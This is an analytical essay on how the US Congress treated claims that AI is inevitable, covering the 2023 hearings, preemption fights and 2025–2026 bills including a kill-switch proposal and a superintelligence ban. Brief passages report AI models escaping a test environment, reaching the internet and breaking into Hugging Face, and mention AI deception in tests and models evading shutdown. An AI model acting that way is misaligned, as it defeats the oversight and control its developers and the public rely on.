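Dally was right about software that companies had already published, since no law can recall every copy, but the most capable systems were different. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, told senators that training one cost about a hundred million dollars, while adapting a published one was cheap. Since very few companies could afford the training, he said, governments could stop further releases. Altman had made a similar point in May about advanced chips, many of which Dally's company designed. He said their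 limited supply gave the United States power to set international standards.

### How the pause left the discussion

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The signers included Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

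Bengio and Russell testified to the subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), covers more than two hours of discussion and mentions a pause in AI development once. Blumenthal was talking about training American workers for jobs in AI when he brought up the experts who wanted to pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, because the country was in a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. A moment later he asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Nobody asked Bengio or Russell why they had wanted a pause or whether they still did.

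In his opening statement, Blumenthal called the growth of AI an "inexorable flow of development" and said, "We can condemn it, we can regret it, but it is real." He then immediately turned to the rules he favoured. At the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do at once. Russell wanted an agency and a power to remove dangerous systems from the market, Bengio wanted heavy spending on safety, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wanted compulsory testing.

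In a letter, experts had asked for a halt. Senator Blumenthal judged a halt impossible, and the discussion moved to which rules would suit a technology already on its way. That judgment is the weak step. The rush for profit explains why companies would not stop by themselves, which is why the experts had turned to governments. Blumenthal was predicting what Congress would do, and as a senator he had more influence over that than almost anyone.

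He may still have been right about the votes. Congress rarely passes a major law in six months, so a six-month pause would probably have been out of date before it was enacted. The Future of Life Institute's *Oversight of AI Principles for Regulation Statement* (2023), published the same day, answered him on the principle, saying that the federal government should be able to impose a pause and that the public favoured one by five to one.

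Opponents of a pause could also have argued that China would use the time to catch up. Russell, who had visited China's main AI institutions a month earlier, gave the subcommittee a reason to doubt this. He thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat, since Chinese developers had mostly been building inferior copies. His judgment applied to 2023, and Chinese models later came much closer. But it was the best evidence the senators had that afternoon on whether China would catch up during a pause, and nobody connected it with the pause.

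### Questions that got little time

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, came close to asking whether some systems should exist. According to the U.S. Senate record of the first hearing, he said the fundamental question was how OpenAI decides that a model is "safe enough to have been built". Altman replied by explaining why OpenAI releases its models. He said gradual release gives institutions time to adapt, whereas building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly. Leach rightly objects that these two options leave out not building it. Coons, with two and a half minutes left, asked Altman to return to a method of training models to follow written principles. Altman assumed in his answer about release that AI was coming regardless, though he never said so, and Coons had little time to challenge him.

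Senators spent about a minute on autonomous weapons. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Altman whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said he thought "we shouldn't allow that", then agreed that it could be done. In July Russell called for a ban on algorithms that decide to kill people, and no senator asked him about it.

Senators discussed jobs, but mostly how workers should adapt. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, described a pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded AI companies, expected that AI would eventually replace a large fraction of human work. Altman thought better jobs would follow, though he said governments would have to soften the change. Blumenthal had asked the witnesses for their worst fears, but no one in the exchange proposed a limit on how far employers could replace people.

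In July Hawley described contractors in Kenya who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI. He asked how widespread this was. Amodei said Anthropic relied less on such work, and Blumenthal turned to the need to train Americans for it.

Leach also lists energy use and environmental damage among the neglected harms. Marcus mentioned the climate impact of training models in the first hearing, but as a reason for countries to agree on common rules, so that companies would not have to train a separate model for each country. The Judiciary Committee does not oversee energy policy, which may partly explain the neglect. Congress passed no law after the hearings, so all these questions remained unresolved.

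### A licence to build

The senators who thought nobody could stop AI also proposed requiring companies to get permission to build it. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can just decide to build a plant, and wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed and proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs.

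Montgomery disagreed, saying IBM wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, without a new agency. When Graham pressed her, she agreed that some tools might need a licence. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for a technology with so many uses. Altman told her that existing models did not need licences and that he had much more powerful future systems in mind.

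In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework for legislation that began with licences for companies doing high-risk AI development and an independent body to oversee them. Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of the year, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office. No law followed, although the two senators took up related ideas in later bills.

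A pause bars every company from training a system above the limit, whereas under licensing a regulator decides, for each system, whether the company has met its requirements and may proceed. Leach writes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen. The record contradicts this, since Blumenthal ruled out a pause while drafting a law under which an official could refuse a developer. The paper's discussion of inevitability leaves out these licensing proposals.

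A weaker form of Leach's argument still holds. Legislators who write a licensing law assume that the industry as a whole will go ahead, and the law's value depends on whether the regulator ever refuses a license. The Atomic Energy Commission could have refused a permit for the reactor near Detroit, but it granted one while its own experts still had doubts. Blumenthal told the July hearing that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate, and he wanted people to be able to sue AI companies directly.

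The industry's welcome of regulation did not last either. Two years after Altman's first appearance, he and other executives were urging a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a hearing. Blumenthal, by contrast, again called for licensing in September 2024, and said that testimony had assured senators the horse "was not out of the barn" (Hendrix, 2024).

### How much the study can support

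Only one person coded the hearings, so nobody checked whether another reader would have sorted the passages the same way. Leach looked for a particular kind of assumption and gives representative examples, but doesn't say how often such assumptions came up or how often somebody disagreed with them. Leach's quotation of Blumenthal's remark about the pause matches the official record, but several of the other quotations stop just before a qualification.

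Leach argues that senators dropped the witnesses' caution and treated AI's benefits as proven. One of Leach's examples is a list of uses given by Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee. In the transcript published by Hendrix (2023), Durbin's next words are "And then of course, the danger", which he also calls profound. Another example is Blumenthal's mention of curing cancer and slowing climate change, but he called these "potentially productive uses" in the same sentence and had just said that the hearing had hardly discussed them. Leach also cites Russell's estimate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion as a sign that academics shared the optimism. Russell followed the estimate with Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines could be expected to take control.

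The evidence on inevitability is better, because Blumenthal's and Booker's statements were unqualified and nobody challenged the one about the pause. But the study has no comparison group, such as hearings without industry witnesses or the same senators' remarks before the series began, so it cannot show that senators picked up the idea from the companies. In a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2023, a member also said the genie could not go back in the bottle, and that suppressing American innovation would not stop China. People who agree that a technology has arrived can still disagree about what to do next. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* describes experts telling the House Oversight Committee that the genie was out, so Congress should regulate at once.

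Leach also doubts the technology itself, describing AI models as machines that copy patterns without learning and will never live up to the industry's promises. Progress in AI has made those doubts outdated, but the argument about inevitability does not depend on them. If the industry is right, lawmakers' choices about who builds AI and on what terms matter more.

### Races, journeys and wars

In *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Daniel Stone compared the metaphors used by political leaders, legislators, officials, industry, academics, campaigners and members of the public. He collected about 300,000 words from the European Union, Britain and the United States, many of them from committee meetings, and took the public's words from social media comments on the proceedings. He sorted the metaphors into 22 "narrative frames", or familiar story patterns,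 with 48 variations. Most of the material fell into four frames: a race, a journey, a war and a building project.

Industry speakers consistently described AI development as a race. Stone argues that this metaphor assumes the prize is worth winning and the contest has already begun, so rules serve to make the winner legitimate and nobody asks whether to compete. Officials mostly described a journey, with steps and milestones but often no stated destination. Stone thinks the two metaphors sound alike to legislators, except that industry's names a destination.

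Campaigners and academics framed AI in many ways, often in terms of war. They warned of a grave threat but did not agree on who the enemy was or what victory would be. Stone suspects that the public then assumes the enemy is a hostile foreign state and concludes that the country needs its own companies to win. If so, a campaigner's warning can strengthen the race argument.

This account is plausible, but Stone's published talk gives no counts for each group, so readers cannot tell how much more consistent industry was. He did not test whether the frames changed any legislator's mind. His evidence that metaphors persuade comes from other work, including a Stanford experiment in which about 500 people read the same crime statistics. Participants tended to want more police and prisons if the text described crime as a beast, and social reform if it described crime as a virus. Researchers have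 since disagreed about how strong that effect is.

Stone gives an example of the race frame, quoting Amodei as telling the Judiciary Committee that companies were racing to be first and that others were unlikely to slow down. Those words are not in the printed record of Amodei's spoken testimony in July 2023, though they may come from a written statement. At the hearing, Amodei spoke of "a race to the top on safety" and said that new models should have to pass tests before companies could release them.

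## Advanced AI in Congress, 2025 and 2026

On 22 May 2025, while the senators who had led the AI hearings still hoped to write federal rules, the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The provision was a small part of a budget bill more than a thousand pages long, which passed by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a term that covers software used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other product. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

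The House proposed a moratorium on state AI rules, not on AI development, and offered no federal rules to replace them. Congress would have set aside, in a single step, questions that states had already answered.

### Ninety-nine to one

Supporters of the moratorium relied on the argument that if states slowed American companies down, Chinese companies would overtake them. Two weeks before the House vote, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman of OpenAI told the senators that his company would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of rules.

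That argument fits some of the state laws covered by the House provision much better than others. A state that made companies delay training a powerful model could plausibly reduce the country's lead. But Illinois has required employers since 2020 to tell job applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, and that requirement seems unlikely to help China.

While Congress was passing almost nothing on AI, state legislatures were mostly writing laws about particular uses of it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. Much of the early legislation dealt with government's own use of AI, and later bills reached into private fields such as insurance pricing. Both parties often supported these laws, partly because neither had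 a settled position on AI. Sponsors could also attach a bill to whichever policy field was least contentious, which the paper calls "subsystem shopping". Agreement became rarer as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from task forces to real restrictions. The study cannot show which questions state legislatures ignored, because only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it and the case studies cover only laws that passed.

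In the Senate, Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, because the procedure for budget bills excludes provisions that don't affect the budget. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on child safety and on her state's law against AI imitations of singers' voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, withdrew a day later, and moved to delete the provision. On 1 July the Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

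The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to delete the provision after the deal collapsed, and senators who wanted a different form of preemption could vote with Blackburn and still pursue it. A month later, Illinois directly addressed whether to allow one use of AI by barring companies from using it to provide therapy.

### The executive order and the March plan

Congress rejected preemption again before the end of 2025, when an attempt to add it to the annual defence bill failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, companies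 "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, much as Cruz had proposed. He also asked two regulatory agencies to consider whether federal reporting rules and the federal ban on deceptive practices could override state laws. His main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to give false results. He said state laws could "stymie innovation" and accused his predecessor of having tried to "paralyze this industry", but he did not claim that AI would arrive whatever governments did.

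In the order, Trump also asked his advisers for a bill to recommend to Congress. The White House published the resulting *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework is a non-binding list of recommendations. Those recommendations would take authority over three subjects away from the states.

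The White House plan would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. A state could no longer tell a company how to test a model before release or what to disclose about its training. States also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. An employer may lawfully judge a video interview by eye, so the Illinois rule for employers who use software might not survive. Disputes over such rules are often about whether using a machine changes the risk, and the plan would largely settle that question in advance. Finally, states could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, a protection similar to the one Section 230 gives websites.

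States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and their rules for their own use of AI. They would also keep control of zoning, so a town could still refuse a data centre, but its state could not regulate the models a company trained in one.

The White House also asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. It preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards, and wanted national security agencies to understand the most advanced models well enough to plan for their dangers. Those agencies would have been responsible for the worst risks without having the power to reject a model.

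There is a good case for replacing state rules with a single federal standard, but neither the 2025 moratorium nor the executive order supplied one. Companies release a model everywhere at once, so a strict rule in California in effect governs users in Texas, who have no vote there. Small companies also find it harder than large ones to follow many different laws. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* adds the race argument, describing an "AI Cold War" with China.

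Republicans disagreed about the terms. Two days before the White House published its plan, Blackburn released her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act". The law firm Alston & Bird reports that she differed from the administration on copyright and developers' liability, and that she wanted to repeal Section 230.

### A narrower trade

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on developing AI, but not on using it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As a further concession to the states, the preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

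The draft would have turned the main parts of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into national requirements. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the largest developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and pay for outside audits. State attorneys general could help enforce the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the system on $100 million a year, nearly seven times its existing budget.

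Two California laws are examples of what states would have lost. One requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train their models on. The other requires large AI companies to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have replaced part of this second law with voluntary standards. Scrutiny of where training data comes from would also have narrowed, because the federal transparency rules would have applied only to the most advanced developers.

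DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) recounts that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Some Republicans also objected. Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal proposal so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

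The sponsors changed the bill in that direction and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It kept the audits and incident reports and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, limited preemption to three functions. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. The lightest duties would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations, and the heavier ones to developers with large research budgets.

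The most important addition was an emergency power. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Covering internal use matters because a company can run a dangerous model without ever selling it. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A company could still go ahead until the government stepped in, whereas the licences that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 would have required it to satisfy a regulator first.

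The sponsors accepted the race argument but drew a different conclusion from it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". She also mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us".

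A statement collected by Capitol Releases praised the new bill's narrower preemption, but some supporters worried that state laws would lapse before their federal replacements were ready. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation. That is a serious gap, since it took an insider's documents to show what Meta knew about Instagram.

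### The warnings of September 2026

Before September, Congress argued mainly about who should regulate AI and on what terms. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several Anthropic employees publicly agreed and dozens of members of Congress called for action. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

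Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Altman had welcomed licensing in 2023 but argued for light-touch regulation in 2025. All three men were rivals in the AI race, which officials kept citing as the reason not to slow down.

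A senior Democrat on one committee dismissed the warnings, telling Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This criticism has some merit, since a prediction of human extinction cannot be checked against past cases. But Bachrach and Baratz's rule of anticipated reactions suggests that fear of such scorn can also keep legislators from asking questions.

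### The case against a halt

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed any emergency law. He told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that members should handle AI as they had earlier technologies. Two days later he added that companies could regulate themselves and were free to slow down. "But we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

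Many members shared his concern about China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that the leading nation in AI would "command the high ground in military power". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties agreed that the United States needed to keep its lead.

Johnson's worry is reasonable. Unlike the supersonic airliner of 1971, a better AI system is useful to an army even if no customer wants it. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and a halt that only one side observes could leave that side weaker. Someone who thinks the main danger of AI is that a hostile government will have the best systems should want the United States to keep developing it.

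The argument does not support everything Johnson concluded from it, because it applies to a long, one-sided halt, while most of the bills before Congress would require tests, audits or a way to switch a system off. China also regulates AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies to put public chatbots through a government security assessment and register them. Those rules mainly concern political content, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from competing.

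The effect of a pause also depends on the size of the lead. If American companies are nine months ahead and both countries otherwise improve at the same rate, a six-month American pause would shorten the lead to three months. A pause is riskier if Chinese developers can copy or steal American work, and it uses up time that the leader might need more later. But the President told the United Nations that month that the country was ahead of China "by a lot", which makes a short pause look less risky.

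Johnson's belief that companies would slow down voluntarily is the weakest part of his case. A company that stops alone loses customers and money without making AI much safer, so each has a reason to keep going as long as the others do. The race argument applies to companies too, and it is a reason for a rule that covers all of them.

### What the President said

In mid-September Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. At the United Nations on 22 September he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

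Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

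Over two months, Trump went from denying the danger to accepting that somebody had to manage it. He kept making the race argument and never endorsed a binding limit. The government's main safeguard, introduced in August, was a voluntary security review of advanced models before release.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether some AI should exist at all. They announced their plan on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation, and published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Coxon had issued his warning on social media, but Sanders and Casar put the question to Congress as legislators, so it is now on the record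 by the test used for earlier technologies.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it. People who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

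The definition of superintelligence is the hardest part of the proposed ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but this definition includes AI that only matches it. The day Sanders and Casar announced the plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president said Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people. A regulator could read the ban as covering products already on sale.

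Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Safety researchers had for years been reporting deception by AI models in tests, so the bill needs either a threshold for how much deception counts or a regulator with wide discretion.

Some critics in the technology industry told Casar that a domestic pause should wait for an international agreement. He answered that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". His claim is slightly too strong, because Boeing certifies much of its own work, though the FAA has the last word. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Steinhauser had already called for an enforceable deal between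 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Xi was in Washington on a state visit when Sanders and Casar published the bill. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted the two governments to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. A deal that both sides could verify would answer Johnson's objection more directly than anything Congress can do alone.

In March, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had proposed barring companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. The halt would have been easier to enforce than a ban on a capability, because inspectors can locate data centres, but it would have restricted harmless uses of computing along with dangerous ones.

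### The other bills

In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who ran the 2023 hearings, introduced a bill to make the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. The bill would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in the testing. Hawley said a year later that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it".

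Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Someone who thinks AI is inevitable can easily support a kill switch, but it works only if the model cannot evade it and nobody else has a copy of the model.

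In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune of South Dakota and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a successor to an AI bill that they had got through committee in the previous Congress. They had not released the text by mid-September, and Thune doubted that it would get "any traction". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If senators kept all three parts, the bill would trade state AI laws for a federal power to block models.

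Several proposals belong in more than one row of the table below, which places each by its main effect.

| Question | Proposal | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Sanders–Casar, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced development until a new department has rules |
| Whether | Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez, data centre moratorium | Stops construction until Congress passes an AI safety law |
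| On what conditions | Obernolte–Trahan, FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and incident reports, and allows emergency suspension |
| On what conditions | Hawley–Blumenthal, federal testing | Makes developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department |
| On what conditions | Lieu–Moran, kill switch | Requires a means of shutdown and lets the government order one |
| On what conditions | Senate draft of September 2026 | Creates a duty of care and a power to block models |
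| On what conditions | Gottheimer–Lawler, Stop Rogue AI Act | Asks for voluntary federal guidelines on deploying AI agents |
| How fast | White House recommendations, March 2026 | Speeds up permits for AI infrastructure and loosens rules for trials |
| Who decides | House moratorium, 2025 | Suspends state AI laws for ten years |

The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), sets the mildest of the conditions. Common Dreams contrasts its voluntary guidelines with the powers Sanders and Casar wanted.

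Congress enacted none of these. The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the state moratorium, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to write the first rules. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard but that the patchwork of state laws would survive. Any bills the old Congress does not pass expire on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

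### A committee for AI that builds AI

In September, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI because responsibility is now scattered across committees for defence, labour, energy and consumer protection. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress calls for a joint committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. The think tank considers the danger urgent because each generation of systems could speed up the next, leaving people less time to notice and correct faults.

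A joint committee could keep the question of whether to allow such research permanently on the agenda. But other members might leave the subject to it, as they did with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The anonymous Democrat who dismissed Coxon's warning supported a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me". Sponsors could reduce this risk by choosing some members who doubt the industry and letting other committees keep their powers.

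### Slowing down as a safety measure

In earlier debates, questions about speed were usually about how soon the state would remove obstacles. With advanced AI, the speed of development affects the risk. If companies train a more capable model before they understand the last one, their mistakes may carry over to a system that is harder to control. A person can accept that powerful AI is coming and still think it would be much safer if it arrived two years later.

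Amodei acted on this view on 30 November, when he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from large amounts of data. He said the company needed the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime.

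The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay of at least 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is at most about one day for every fourteen that the company waits. The forecast depends on a model of how AI research speeds itself up, which nobody can check yet. But one would expect a small effect when one company pauses part of its work and its rivals carry on.

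The estimate counts against Johnson's hope that companies can set the pace themselves, and suggests that a brief national pause might achieve little if other countries ignored it. Anthropic may still use the six weeks well, since a company can fix a security weakness in that time even if the most dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would.

### Europe delays its rules

The European Union slowed its regulation instead. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, including some kinds of social scoring, and puts conditions on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus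 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply because the technical standards were not ready. That was a fair complaint, but people judged by such systems will go without the promised protections for another sixteen months. Companies will also have built the systems into their hiring and lending by then, which will make the rules harder to apply. The delay still differs from the American moratorium of 2025, in which the House would have suspended state rules without writing any of its own. European legislators had already decided what the duties would be and postponed them.

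The EU postponed only some of its AI rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect the general-purpose models behind chatbots and restrict their sale in Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The July amendment also banned apps that use AI to create fake nude pictures of real people, from 2 December.

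## What the cases share, and whether the inevitability claim caused it

In nearly every case Congress left out an important question, but lawmakers rarely gave inevitability as the reason. The table lists the clearest omission in each case. The last column shows how many years passed between the law, bill or hearing that omitted the question and the time the question came up again.

| Case | Form of the claim | Question left out | Who had raised it | What brought it back | Years |
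|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, 1926 | None; the industry feared it would fail | Compensation for people beside runways (dropped) | House members | *United States v. Causby* | 20 |
| Nuclear power, 1954 | Race with the Soviet Union | Who pays for a catastrophic accident (dropped) | Francis McCune of General Electric | Insurers and manufacturers held back | 3 |
| Supersonic airliner, 1963–71 | "As surely as tomorrow", and a race with Europe | None | – | – | – |
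| Children's privacy, 1998 | Rules would stunt the internet | Data on teenagers (dropped) | Ed Markey | Leaked documents and lawsuits, but no federal law | 28 so far |
| Drones, 2016 | Delay would cost $10 billion a year | Privacy (dropped) | The GAO and the Senate | The 2018 aviation act, weakly | 2 |
| Self-driving cars, 2017 | The cars are coming, and delay costs lives | Proof that a car can detect pedestrians (no law passed) | Safety groups | A fatal crash in Arizona | Under 1 |
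| Advanced AI, 2023 | The genie is out of the bottle, and China is racing | A pause in development (no law passed) | Experts who signed an open letter | The Sanders–Casar bill | 3 |

Congress dropped a question in the strict sense four times, in 1926, 1954, 1998 and 2016. As far as the record shows, nobody answered any of those questions by saying that the technology was coming anyway. The boldest claims of inevitability concerned the supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding, and AI, on which the Senate hearings produced no law. If such claims were enough to make a legislature drop questions, one would expect the boldest of them to appear in the cases where Congress dropped one. Seven well-known cases can't settle the matter, but they are a reason to doubt that claims of inevitability are enough on their own.

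How soon legislators returned to a question depended a good deal on who raised it. General Electric could stop work on its reactor and insurers could refuse cover, so Congress passed a liability law within three years. People who lived beside runways had nothing to withhold and waited until a chicken farmer sued, although part of the delay was because few planes flew low before the war. Markey is still waiting, even though he had a seat in Congress.

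### Questions that recur

Legislators give little scrutiny to harms that build up slowly. They held five days of hearings on radioactive waste in 1959 and set no deadline. Aircraft noise became a national issue only after the jets were flying. The supersonic airliner is the exception. Its damage to the ozone layer would have taken years to notice, but members still heard about it and then funded a three-year study. Ozone got that attention because opponents were already trying to win a vote on cost and noise, and welcomed another argument.

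Congress also tends to overlook people who neither buy nor sell the technology, such as the Causbys on their farm, Kenneth Zeran answering death threats, or a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Nuclear power was an exception. Insurers worried most about people living near a reactor, because a court could have ordered the company to compensate them. Congress seems to consider bystanders when somebody with money expects to be liable for their injuries. If so, when a law removes liability, Congress also loses the witness most likely to bring up the bystanders.

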